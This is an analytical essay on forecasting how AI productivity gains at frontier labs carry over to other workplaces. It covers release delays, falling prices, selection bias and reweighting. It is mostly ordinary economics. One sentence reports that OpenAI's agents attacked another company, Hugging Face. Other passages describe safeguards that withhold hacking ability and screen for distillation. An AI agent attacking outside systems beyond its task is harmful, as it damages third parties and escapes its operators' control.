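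The gains look even more concentrated in money terms. When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour by household income, the 10% of workers with the most valuable time savings accounted for 68% of the total value. This measure is crude, because household income can include a spouse's salary and an hour saved by a well-paid lawyer isn't worth her hourly rate if she spends it on something trivial. But if it is roughly right, a forecast of economic growth depends mainly on what happens in well-paid office jobs, which resemble lab jobs more than the average job does.

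Exaggeration may account for some of the concentration. METR doubted several of the highest answers in its own survey, and one mistaken answer of 12 hours adds as much to the total as 12 accurate answers of one hour. If three of the nine heavy users in the example actually save four hours each, the total falls to 174 hours, and the remaining six account for 41% of it, compared with 55% for the original nine. A few people would still save far more than everyone else, but the other users would account for a larger share of the total.

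Heavy AI use by some workers may also lead employers to expect more of everyone else. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. The difference may arise because demanding employers pushed their staff harder to use AI. But if widespread use itself raises expectations, more of the saved time will turn into output as AI spreads, and today's small overall gains will understate what the same tools can do in workplaces where everyone has them, as is already the case at AI labs.

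For a forecast about ordinary workers in a particular field, it makes more sense to start with AI users in that field. About a quarter of workers in health care and social assistance, for example, already save at least an hour a week with AI. What they use it for and what stops their colleagues from doing the same are probably better guides to a typical nurse's next few years than the experience of Anthropic's most productive engineer.

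## How long the labs' lead lasts

Lab staff are ahead of other workers partly because they get new models first. After a release, most employers still use the model much less than the lab does, because of the cost or because their staff haven't worked out what to do with it. To predict from a lab's experience when other employers will see similar gains, a forecaster has to estimate three delays: from first internal use to public release, from release to a cheap or open-weight equivalent (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), and from availability to routine use.

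### From first internal use to release

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after the company had spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage Anthropic's own systems. The system card came out on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card. But Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners, for defending computer systems, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026).

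The public therefore waited 105 days for the kind of model that staff had been using since February. Fable 5 was newer and generally stronger than Mythos Preview, so on many tasks the public got a better model than the one staff had started with.

The delay was 105 days for an accountant, but a security researcher without special access was still waiting for equivalent capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which is reserved for vetted partners. When Fable's safeguards detect a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Another safeguard covers the development of frontier language models, including the systems used to train them, so outsiders can't use Fable 5 for some of the work that Anthropic's own researchers do.

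Governments can also change the delay. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 127 days after staff first used Mythos Preview.

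OpenAI's delay for GPT-6 Astra seems to have been shorter. Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of computing, valued at customer prices, rose from about $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August, and guessed that staff had got Astra in late July. OpenAI launched the model for a limited set of organisations on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By the following week it was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the service for developers (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Astra*). If Willison is right, the delay was about six weeks. The dollar figure could also have risen because researchers were using a more expensive model without doing more work, but that would still point to a new model.

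Going by Willison's guess, some of the work behind OpenAI's mid-August figures, such as the 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, probably relied on a model that no other company could buy until September.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post in which he said that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months. Changing a product schedule takes more commitment than answering a survey, so this is better evidence than most staff estimates. But Sottiaux posted it two days after the launch, when OpenAI had just started selling the model.

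A lab may already have a newer model when it releases one to the public. On 8 September, five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI published a mathematical proof by a model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Comparing the best internal model with the best public one each day is therefore a better measure of the lead than how long each model takes to come out, which doesn't account for newer internal models.

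Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* estimates the lead from METR's chart of Anthropic's models. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 5.4 if the suspension of Fable is counted. A five-point gap is equivalent to four months of progress if the index rises by 15 points a year and two months if it rises by 30, although the public lacks the same amount of capability in both cases.

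Labs can't always make full use of their head start. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and further tightened internal security because of early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

### From release to a cheap equivalent

Once a lab releases a model, employers with enough money no longer have to wait for it, but other users have to ration it. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) compares a research run at Anthropic with the most generous consumer subscription, which costs $200 a month. The run produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, which would cost around $1,250 at the highest public list price. The subscription, used to its limit, provides about three million tokens in the same time. Anthropic used an unreleased model whose true cost is unknown, so the tenfold gap is a better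 measure of the amount of work than of its cost.

Prices have fallen quickly since April, when Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost $50 at its launch in June, according to VKTR, and Fable 5.2 cost $40 by late November. That is a 68% fall in under eight months, or about sixfold a year if it continued. But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos seemed to cost about five times as much as earlier models. So although the price of a given capability can fall, Anthropic's best public model, at $40, was still more expensive than its best model before Mythos.

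The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. The table shows how long the tokens in Anthropic's research run would take to become ten times cheaper, and fit within the $200 plan, at various rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in price | Time until ten times cheaper |
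|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 13 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months |
| 900-fold | 4 months |

Which row applies probably depends on the task, so a single figure for how soon a capability becomes cheap would mislead many users. List prices also don't account for how many tokens a model needs to finish a job.

Open-weight models offer another route, because any company with suitable hardware can run them. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with broadly similar results on mathematics and coding tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the best models by about three months on average.

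Epoch's estimate is more than a year old, and it measures benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of a model that does well on short tests but poorly on long tasks. It also predates Mythos. Todd found that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. If open-weight developers had kept to the old pace during those two months, a lag of three months' progress would have grown to seven. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, or an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. In either case, followers could catch up again once they trained at a similar scale.

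Labs can slow followers down, too. Fable 5's safeguards also screen for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's output.

### From available to routine

Reasoning models became cheap before many people used them regularly. Hardly any ChatGPT users chose one in the 11 months before August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen to 7%. An open-weight equivalent had been available for almost seven months by then, so the lack of one can't explain the low use.

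The three delays overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them together. A law firm that can afford Astra doesn't have to wait for an open-weight version, and it can train its staff on an older model before Astra comes out. Liberty suggests that a company may benefit more from a slightly weaker model that it has built deeply into its work than from a stronger one.

### AI coding in 2025 and 2026

Coding provides the best evidence on how far other workplaces are behind the labs, because figures on AI-written code or agent use exist for both the labs and outside firms. However, the figures below cover less than two years.

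Agents were becoming common at the labs when many developers elsewhere had barely started using them. In a mid-2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 14% of developers said they used agents at work every day, and 31% said they used them at least occasionally. In early 2026, DX, a company that measures software teams' work, found that AI had written about 27% of the code its customers' developers merged, up from 22% a quarter earlier. Google, which owns a frontier lab but also employs many ordinary software engineers, said around the same time that agents wrote about half of its code.

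| Date | Group | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic technical staff, from memory | Claude used in 28% of work |
| Mid-2025 | Developers surveyed by Stack Overflow | 14% use agents daily |
| August 2025 | Anthropic technical staff | Claude used in 59% of work |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | AI writes most of the code |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's average engineer | Most AI use is through Codex |
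| Early 2026 | DX's customers | AI writes about 27% of merged code |
| Early 2026 | Google | AI writes about half of the code |

Ordinary software firms in early 2026 used AI roughly as much as Anthropic's staff remembered using it in August 2024, which suggests a lag of about 18 months. The comparison is loose because one figure is a share of all work and the other is a share of code.

Comparing only code gives a similar answer. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025. If the AI-written share of code at DX's customers kept rising by five percentage points a quarter, it would pass half in spring 2027, about a year and a half later. Much stronger agents have come out since DX took its measurement, so these firms may well pass half sooner, or may already have. These figures are consistent with a lag of one to one and a half years for the average software firm, but are not enough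 to narrow that range.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within 12 months. In October, a month after the first deadline passed, he said the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. If so, Anthropic's most advanced customers were almost no time behind it.

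Amodei's statement is hard to check because AI's share depends on which code is counted. The share is larger if every throwaway script is included than if only code that goes into products is. Writing 90% of the code is also much less than doing 90% of the job. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers still couldn't fully delegate most of their work to AI.

For software developers as a whole, the forecast was clearly too early. AI was writing under a third of their code around the time when Amodei had expected it to be writing essentially all code. He was right about the direction, and may have been right about the level at his own company. His mistake was to expect the rest of the world to follow the lab with almost no lag.

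Coding is probably among the fastest occupations to follow a lab, because developers can install an agent themselves and test its output within minutes, and the labs train their models heavily on code. A hospital pharmacist can't install or test an agent as easily, which suggests 12 to 18 months is a lower limit for much of health care. But occupations that adopt agents later also start with better ones. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters moved to Codex only about four months after its engineers, so a similar office whose managers push the change as hard could take less time than software firms did.

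The labs would also have to keep training models for other people's work. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that speeding up AI research doesn't require a model that is good at designing PowerPoint slides. A lab that cared mainly about its own research might put off training for office tasks, and office workers elsewhere would then fall further behind than the coding record suggests.

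### Whether the labs will keep releasing their best models

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, partly because a delay before release holds back more progress when models improve faster. If they improve twice as fast, a three-month delay holds back as much progress as a six-month delay used to. METR found that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

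Patel suspects that the delay will also get longer, because releasing a model takes work that slows down research. The lab has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers. Patel also thinks AI is a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish, and that labs may then fear that each release will provoke a backlash from the public or the government, whereas internal use will attract less attention.

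A lab may care less about selling access if it expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) before its rivals. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's evidence for this, a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The letter also includes an estimate that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

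These are an investor's estimates of how Anthropic uses its computers, and they don't show whether it will stop selling access. The company could use a third of Claude's output itself and still release every model within weeks.

Safety concerns give labs another reason to hold models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and staff were discussing whether to never release future ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

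The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common the view is. A lab can also overcome such worries, as Anthropic did. In April it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but nine weeks later it released Fable 5 after building new safeguards. However, those safeguards withheld the most dangerous abilities, which may be harder to separate from the rest in stronger models.

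Labs' main incentive to keep selling their best models is money. As Todd notes, revenue pays for the computing power they need to train the next model. A lab that stopped selling its best models would have to raise that money from investors, and would lose customers to a rival with a slightly weaker model. Some of those customers are competitors, such as Meta, which reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Patel's argument applies best to a lab so far ahead, or so well funded, that it no longer needs this income. Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in 2026 that neither could withhold its best models for long without giving the other a chance to take its customers.

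Computing power is scarce, though, and a lab can't sell the hours that its own agents use. Todd reported that the price of renting it had risen 30% in four months. A lab will keep selling access as long as customers pay more for an hour of computing than the lab thinks that hour is worth for research. If research became valuable enough, a lab might raise prices or tighten usage limits long before it stopped releasing models, and small firms would fall behind first.

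New rules could instead give customers each model before the lab may use it to build the next one. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to develop a stronger one. Patel would also require that the public have the model during that period. Lab staff could still use it for other work.

I think partial release is more likely than a complete halt over the next year or so. Most office workers would still get strong models within months, while people in biology, cybersecurity and AI research would get restricted versions or none. Mills describes a related option, in which labs keep their best models inside and give outsiders access through products for particular fields. A chemist might then be able to use a model for chemistry but not be able to try it on anything else.

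### Forecasting with a delay that changes

If the delay between internal and public models changes, a forecaster who assumed it was constant would be wrong about how fast public models improve, as well as about when each one arrives. Suppose the delay grows from three months to five over a year. The public starts the year with what the lab had three months earlier and ends it with what the lab had five months earlier, so in 12 months it receives only ten months' worth of the lab's progress. If the delay instead shrank from three months to one, the public would receive 14 months' worth.

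The error matters less for an ordinary workplace than for one that adopts models immediately. A software firm might be 18 months behind Anthropic, with 3.5 of those months due to the release delay. If that delay doubles and nothing else changes, the firm will be 21.5 months behind, about a fifth longer. For a start-up that adopts every model on its first day, the release delay is the whole lag, so the lag will double.

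If a lab never releases a model, its past release delays don't help predict how long its lead will last. Other workplaces would have to wait for a rival or an open-weight developer to match the model, and they might wait longer than usual, because followers couldn't learn from the output of a model they couldn't access. A forecaster would need to know how far ahead of its competitors the lab was, which the lab's own staff may not know.

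## Selection effects and how to adjust a lab's figure

A forecaster who knows when a hospital will get a lab's current tools must still estimate how much the hospital will gain from them. The lab's gain is a biased guide because its people, tasks and tools differ from the hospital's. Some of these selection effects make a lab's figure too high for other workplaces, and others make it too low. Simple arithmetic can correct for a few of them, but most of the numbers required have to come from outside the lab.

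### Why a lab's figure may be too high

If staff use an unreleased model, their gain is too high a forecast for anyone who can't use that model yet. The bias fades once the lab releases the model, except for people who get a restricted version. But access to models probably isn't the main difference between lab staff and other users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how much of each group's AI output came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. In June 2026 the share was 99.8% for OpenAI's staff, 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individual users. Customers could use Codex too, so much of the gap must come from something else. (Heavy users dominate these shares. Only 17.3% of business users had used Codex at all in the previous four weeks.)

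A lab's larger computing budget also raises its figure. OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its staff use, while other employers have to consider the cost. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts. An engineer who can run ten independent attempts will get at least one solution 97% of the time, but a small firm that can afford only two will get one 51% of the time. Figures for hours saved also leave out the cost of computing. If a firm spends $60 on computing to save an hour of a bookkeeper's time that costs $40, it loses $20.

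Labs hire people who are skilled at their jobs and at using AI. These skills tend to raise the gain on long tasks, though novices often gain more on short, standard ones. Urwin (2026), in *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might*, reports Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude users are significantly more successful at automating tasks than newcomers. Practice may explain this, but people who had little success with Claude may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

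The same problem with skill has occurred in medicine. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The results were good and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients.

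Much of a lab's work is also easy to check, which tends to make the gains from AI larger there than elsewhere. The mix of tasks differs too. Anthropic has found that the tasks people do with Claude tend to need more education than those in the broader economy. Johnston and colleagues also cite research in which large gains on single tasks only partly carried over to the finished product, because people still had to do the later steps.

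Labs build their tools around their own work, so the tools may fit other workplaces less well. *Will It Scale?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a smart thermostat that was supposed to save energy by adjusting the temperature when nobody was home. The savings did not appear in ordinary homes because most customers had undone the energy-saving settings. A bank could similarly limit an agent by blocking its access to customer files. The same agent the lab tested could then no longer do much of the work that had saved the lab's staff time.

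Lab staff can get help from the people who made the tool. A recruiter at OpenAI who can't get Codex to read a spreadsheet may know somebody who can fix it that afternoon. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when a programme expands beyond its original team. Home visits under Head Start, a US programme for young children, improved several outcomes for children and parents in the original study. In the larger programme, visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child, and became less effective.

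Labs also benefit from good news, which affects the figures they publish. OpenAI first reported its 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in a post about research, and warned that overall progress would probably rise by less. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* then used the figure to argue that better models expand what customers can afford to do. The figure may be accurate in both places, but if labs are more likely to publish flattering measurements than dull ones, the published figures will be too high on average even if each is correct. In risk reports, low estimates suit the company, so the bias can be downward.

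### Why it may be too low

Models keep improving, so firms that adopt AI later start with better ones and can save more than a lab's published figure, even if they use AI less well. Suppose an ordinary firm always saves half the share of hours that a lab saves with the same model. The lab published a saving of 20% with last year's model and would save 50% with the one the firm is buying now. The firm would then save 25%.

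A lab may also have had less room to improve. Allcott notes that organisations willing to test a new programme may already do many other things well, which would leave less for the programme to add. Engineers at a lab had probably written scripts for many of their repetitive tasks long before they had AI agents. A letting agency where somebody retypes every tenancy form could gain more from its first good AI agent than the engineers did from theirs.

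Some of a lab's work is also unusually hard for AI because nobody has done it before, whereas most invoices and leases resemble thousands of others. And support for adopting a practice can become cheaper as the practice spreads. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a school behaviour programme whose cost per school fell once states had trained their own coaches. Firms may likewise find it cheaper to set up agents once more consultants and IT departments know how.

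For a typical workplace today, the biases that make a lab's figure too high probably outweigh those that make it too low, because the workplace has neither the lab's advantages nor later models. For the same workplace in three years, the figure could be too high or too low, depending on whether improvements in models add more than the lab's advantages did.

### What happened after the first sites

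Few studies can show how far results from early adopters mislead, because that requires good measurements at many early and late sites. Allcott had such measurements from Opower, a company that mails households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 US utilities had tested these letters in 111 randomised trials on 8.6 million households. Allcott used data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101.

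The letters reduced electricity use by 1.67% in the first ten trials, but by only 1.26% on average in the later ones. Allcott tried to correct for differences between the households, such as electric heating and swimming pools:

| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten trials | 1.67% |
| Forecast for later trials, reweighted | 1.66% |
| Forecast for later trials, linear adjustment | 1.92% |
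| Actual result of later trials | 1.26% |

The first correction barely changed the forecast, and the second made it worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials. Because more of the later homes had electric heating, the linear method predicted larger savings, but actual savings fell.

The corrections failed because they missed other differences. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined earlier, and their customers responded more to the letters. Utilities also tended to start with households that used a lot of electricity and could cut more. More of the utilities that joined later were owned by investors, and their customers responded less. Together, the utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline over time.

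Both Opower and the utilities seem to have known little in advance about where the letters would work best, so early sites can mislead even if nobody chooses them for their likely results. A lab's figures could mislead in the same way. A company that builds AI will have many people whose work suits AI, even though Anthropic didn't hire engineers to make its productivity figures look good.

The reweighted forecast was about a third too high, which is small compared with the possible error in applying an AI lab's gain to a hospital. But Opower sent much the same letter everywhere, and its first customers were ordinary utilities. An earlier experiment, in which researchers delivered similar comparisons by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, was more like an AI lab. Its effects were three to six times larger than those in Opower's first ten programmes.

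Allcott also tested how accurate the estimates would have been without randomised trials. In the first ten programmes, a before-and-after comparison of households, adjusted for the weather, suggested that the letters had cut electricity use by 2.92%. The trials showed that the true effect was 1.67%. This error was three times as large as the error from applying the reweighted early results to later sites. Most of the labs' output figures are before-and-after comparisons, so they may be far from the true effect even for the labs themselves.

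Even a relatively small random sample of sites gave better forecasts than the sites that had gone first. Adjusting for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and far fewer than 25 frontier labs publish figures on their own use. To learn what its tools do for ordinary businesses, a lab could pick 40 at random from a public register, offer them free access and training, and compare them with another 40 picked at random. Some would refuse, and it would be useful to know how many.

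Results in many other fields also shrink at scale. The economist List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, cites an estimate from his earlier work that this happens to 50 to 90% of results, in fields from software development to medicine. One example is the Perry Preschool Project, a small programme whose benefits were worth nearly ten times its cost. It inspired Head Start, which serves almost a million children a year, but Head Start's modest effects on cognitive skills had largely faded by third grade. The estimate measures how often results shrink, not by how much, so a forecaster can't use it to work out what to subtract from a lab's figure.

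Results sometimes shrink because there aren't enough skilled people to repeat them everywhere. After smaller classes raised test scores in an experiment in Tennessee, California reduced class sizes across the state. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, California had to hire many teachers without experience or full certification, and the benefits were much smaller. If thousands of firms reorganise around agents in the same year, they may also struggle to find people who have done it before.

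### When people who expect to gain sign up

Some of the bias comes from people's own choices to join a lab or to answer its surveys. List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, shows how large this kind of bias can be in experiments with volunteers. If people's gains and their inclination to take part follow bell curves, then:

average gain among participants = true average + ρ × σ × λ(p)

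Here ρ is the correlation between a person's gain and their inclination to take part, and σ is the standard deviation of the gains. The last term, λ(p), depends only on p, the share of people who take part. It is 0.80 if half take part and 2.42 if one in fifty does, because the smaller the group, the stronger its members' average inclination to take part.

List works through a case with a modest correlation of 0.3 and gains whose standard deviation equals their average. If the true average gain is 10%, an experiment will show 12.4% when half of the people invited join, 15.3% when one in ten join, and 17.3% when one in fifty join.

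Working at a frontier lab is much rarer than that. If one person in a thousand worked at one, the formula would give about 20%, or 30% with a correlation of 0.6. A bell curve is unreliable that far from its centre, but the calculation suggests that moderate self-selection could double or triple a lab's average gain. Self-selection would not easily explain a tenfold difference between a lab and the rest of the economy. Most of a difference that large would have to come from the tasks, the tools or how many people use AI at all.

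The bias disappears if everyone gains equally, if gains are unrelated to who takes part, or if the people in the forecast selected themselves in the same way. A lab's figure may therefore suit a start-up founded by AI enthusiasts quite well, at least in this respect, but would be a poor guide to a county council that gives an agent to every employee.

List recommends that researchers who rely on volunteers report how many people declined, compare participants with the target population, and show how the result changes with different values of ρ. They can also offer randomly chosen people more money to take part. If the extra money brings in people with smaller gains, the original volunteers weren't typical. A lab could do this inexpensively in its next staff survey, for example with gift vouchers.

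### Regression to the mean

Selection can also happen after a survey, when somebody picks out the most impressive answers. Suppose the average reported gain at a lab is 50%, and one power user reports 100%. Some of the differences between people's answers are real, and some come from errors, such as a poor guess or an unusually good month. If 60% of the variation is real, the best estimate of the power user's gain is:

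50% + 0.6 × (100% − 50%) = 80%

The estimate is lower than the reported gain because more people have moderate gains than very large ones. Among people who report a gain of 100%, more will therefore have gained 70% and overestimated than gained 130% and underestimated. The same formula raises the lowest answers, giving 20% for a colleague who reports no gain.

A lab could estimate the 60% by asking the same people again a few weeks later. If their gains haven't changed and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers is the share of the variation that comes from real differences in gains. But an enthusiast who exaggerates in June will probably exaggerate in July too, and the calculation would count that exaggeration as a real difference, so the true share is likely to be lower than the correlation.

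The formula doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, because it leaves the average at 50%. It also has to use the average for the workplace the report comes from, since a very large reported gain deserves more doubt where gains are usually small. If an accountant reports a gain of 100% at a firm where the average is 15%, and 60% of the variation is again real, the best estimate is 66%, not the 80% that an average of 50% would give.

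The same thing happens when a company picks the best of several results. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) examines companies that test several options and adopt the one that did best. The winner's measured result is too high on average, because luck helped it win. Suppose ten departments at a lab each save exactly 30% of their time, but the measurements have a standard deviation of ten points. The best-looking department will appear to save about 45% on average. With 50 departments, that figure rises to about 52%. Readers of a case study about a lab's most successful team should therefore ask how many other teams the lab looked at.

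### Reweighting by type of worker and task

A lab's average reflects the lab's mix of work. Reweighting replaces that mix with the mix in the target population, which could be a hospital, an industry or a whole country. The forecaster divides work into types, such as experienced lawyers reviewing contracts or new clerks processing invoices, and calculates:

G = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the share of time the lab saves on the first type of work, s₁ is that type's share of working hours in the target population, and G is the forecast saving. An invented example with four broad types of work shows how the formula works.

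| Type of work | Share of lab's hours | Share of target's hours | Time saved at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Documents and letters | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Meetings | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Physical work and care | 0% | 40% | Unknown |

The lab saves 29% of its time overall. If we weight the lab's savings by the target's task shares, coding contributes 2% (5% × 40%) and documents contribute 7.5%, so the known part of the forecast is 9.5%. Most of the drop from 29% occurs because the target does little coding.

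The formula can't be applied to the last row, physical work and care, because the lab has nobody who does this work. If AI saves no time there, the target population saves 9.5% in total. If AI saves a fifth of the time there, perhaps by taking over the paperwork between visits, the total is 17.5%. Reweighting the lab's results can't show which total is right, so the forecaster has to get a figure from a hospital or give a range.

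Types that are rare at a lab cause a milder version of this problem. If 1% of a lab's staff work in accounts, compared with 10% of the target population, each accountant counts ten times as much in the forecast as in the lab's own average, so one accountant's bad month could noticeably change the result.

Reweighting also assumes that a type of work gains as much from AI elsewhere as at the lab. Allcott's households had similar measured characteristics but responded differently, and lawyers may too. OpenAI's lawyers review contracts for a company that wants them to use agents, whereas a law firm that bills by the hour may have little reason to finish sooner. Defining types of work more narrowly reduces this problem, but it leaves fewer people in each type and more types that nobody at the lab does.

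Labs could make reweighting much easier by publishing their gains for each job and task instead of a single average. Outsiders could then weight those gains by each job and task's share of work in their own workplace, and see which of their jobs are missing from the lab's data.

### From a lab's saving to an economy's

A simpler calculation multiplies three numbers to get the overall time saved: the share of work that suits AI, the share of workers who use it, and the share of time it saves them on that work. The numbers below are illustrative.

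| | Lab | Economy now | Economy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work suited to AI | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Workers who use AI | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| Time saved on suitable work | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Time saved overall | 30% | 2.25% | 9% |

The lab saves over 13 times as much as the economy does now. If adoption and the time saved on suitable work both double, the economy saves four times as much as before, but still less than a third as much as the lab. Most of the remaining gap comes from the economy's smaller share of suitable work, and the rest from its slightly lower adoption.

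A lab's own experience is most informative about the time saved on suitable work. A forecaster should first correct its 50% figure for exaggeration and for extra work that nobody needed. The corrected figure shows roughly what practised people can achieve with good tools, but not how soon other workers will match them. The 25% figure has to come from trials and surveys outside the lab.

A lab can supply only part of the evidence on the share of suitable work. Its staff may be the first to notice that a new model can reconcile accounts or plan a delivery route, which would raise the suitable share above 20%. But only national data on jobs can show how many people spend their time on those tasks. If better models raised the suitable share from 20% to 40%, the later saving would rise from 9% to 18%, so this input deserves as much attention as the other two.

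A lab's experience provides almost no information about adoption elsewhere, since its own adoption is close to 100%. The 45% in the example is the share of US workers who used AI for work at least monthly in the summer of 2026.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who use AI tend to have the most work suited to it. Suppose suitable tasks make up 30% of users' work and about 12% of everyone else's, so that the overall average is still 20%. The saving is then 45% × 30% × 25%, or about 3.4%, which is 1.5 times the figure in the table. In that case, later adopters will add less than early ones did, because less of their work is suitable.

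### Acemoglu's method and its critics

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a similar calculation to forecast AI's effect on productivity. It applies a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affects 5% of tasks by value and cuts their cost by 14%, productivity rises by 0.7%.

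The method counts costs instead of hours, so it gives a smaller number for the same change. If wages make up 60% of all costs, saving 2.25% of working hours reduces total costs by 1.35%, minus the cost of the AI. A lab that reports only hours saved leaves out both the wage share and the cost of the AI.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, gives his forecast as 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered it to below 0.55% to allow for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because the right decision depends on context and nobody can measure success objectively. This adjustment corrects for one of the biases in a lab's figure, which is that results from work that is easy to check don't carry over fully to other work.

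The blogger thought a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year was plausible, or about 7% over the decade. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, such as faster research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could advance by spending money on computing power.

Acemoglu's inputs also look too low. According to the St. Louis Fed's survey, AI was saving 2.16% of all US working hours by early 2026. If people used half of that time productively and wages make up 60% of costs, productivity would already be about 0.65% higher, before subtracting the cost of the AI. That is nearly as much as the 2024 draft predicted for the whole decade. Workers may have overstated their savings, but they would have to be very wrong for the forecast to hold for another eight years while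 models keep improving. The problem is with the inputs rather than the method, which would give a higher forecast with newer data.

The missing research effect is harder to adjust for, but a lab's experience helps. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence that AI can speed up research in at least one field. It is much weaker evidence for fields such as agriculture, where an experiment may take a whole growing season. A forecaster who includes faster research should add it to the growth rate rather than count it as a one-off saving.

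## Whether lab experience forecasts misuse

The corrections above, including reweighting, all produce an average, such as the time a whole economy saves. An average can be the wrong thing to forecast for misuse, because a few capable people can do most of the harm.

Suppose a serious attack takes a skill level of 100, and the 1,000 people who want to carry it out have levels between 10 and 60. A tool that makes all of them 20% more skilled brings the best of them to 72, so still none of them can carry it out. Another tool doubles the skill of two people at level 60 and does nothing for the other 998. The average gain is only 0.2%, but those two people can now carry out the attack.

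Heavy and expert users are therefore better evidence about misuse than about growth, provided an attacker could do what they did. But the level people reach matters more than their percentage gain. If an attack requires a skill level of 100, a security expert who goes from 90 to 180 can carry it out, but that doesn't tell us whether a student starting at 10 could reach 100.

Some misuse does depend on averages. Losses from online fraud depend on how many ordinary criminals use AI and how much it helps each of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects something similar for hacking. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals much.

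### How attackers differ from lab staff

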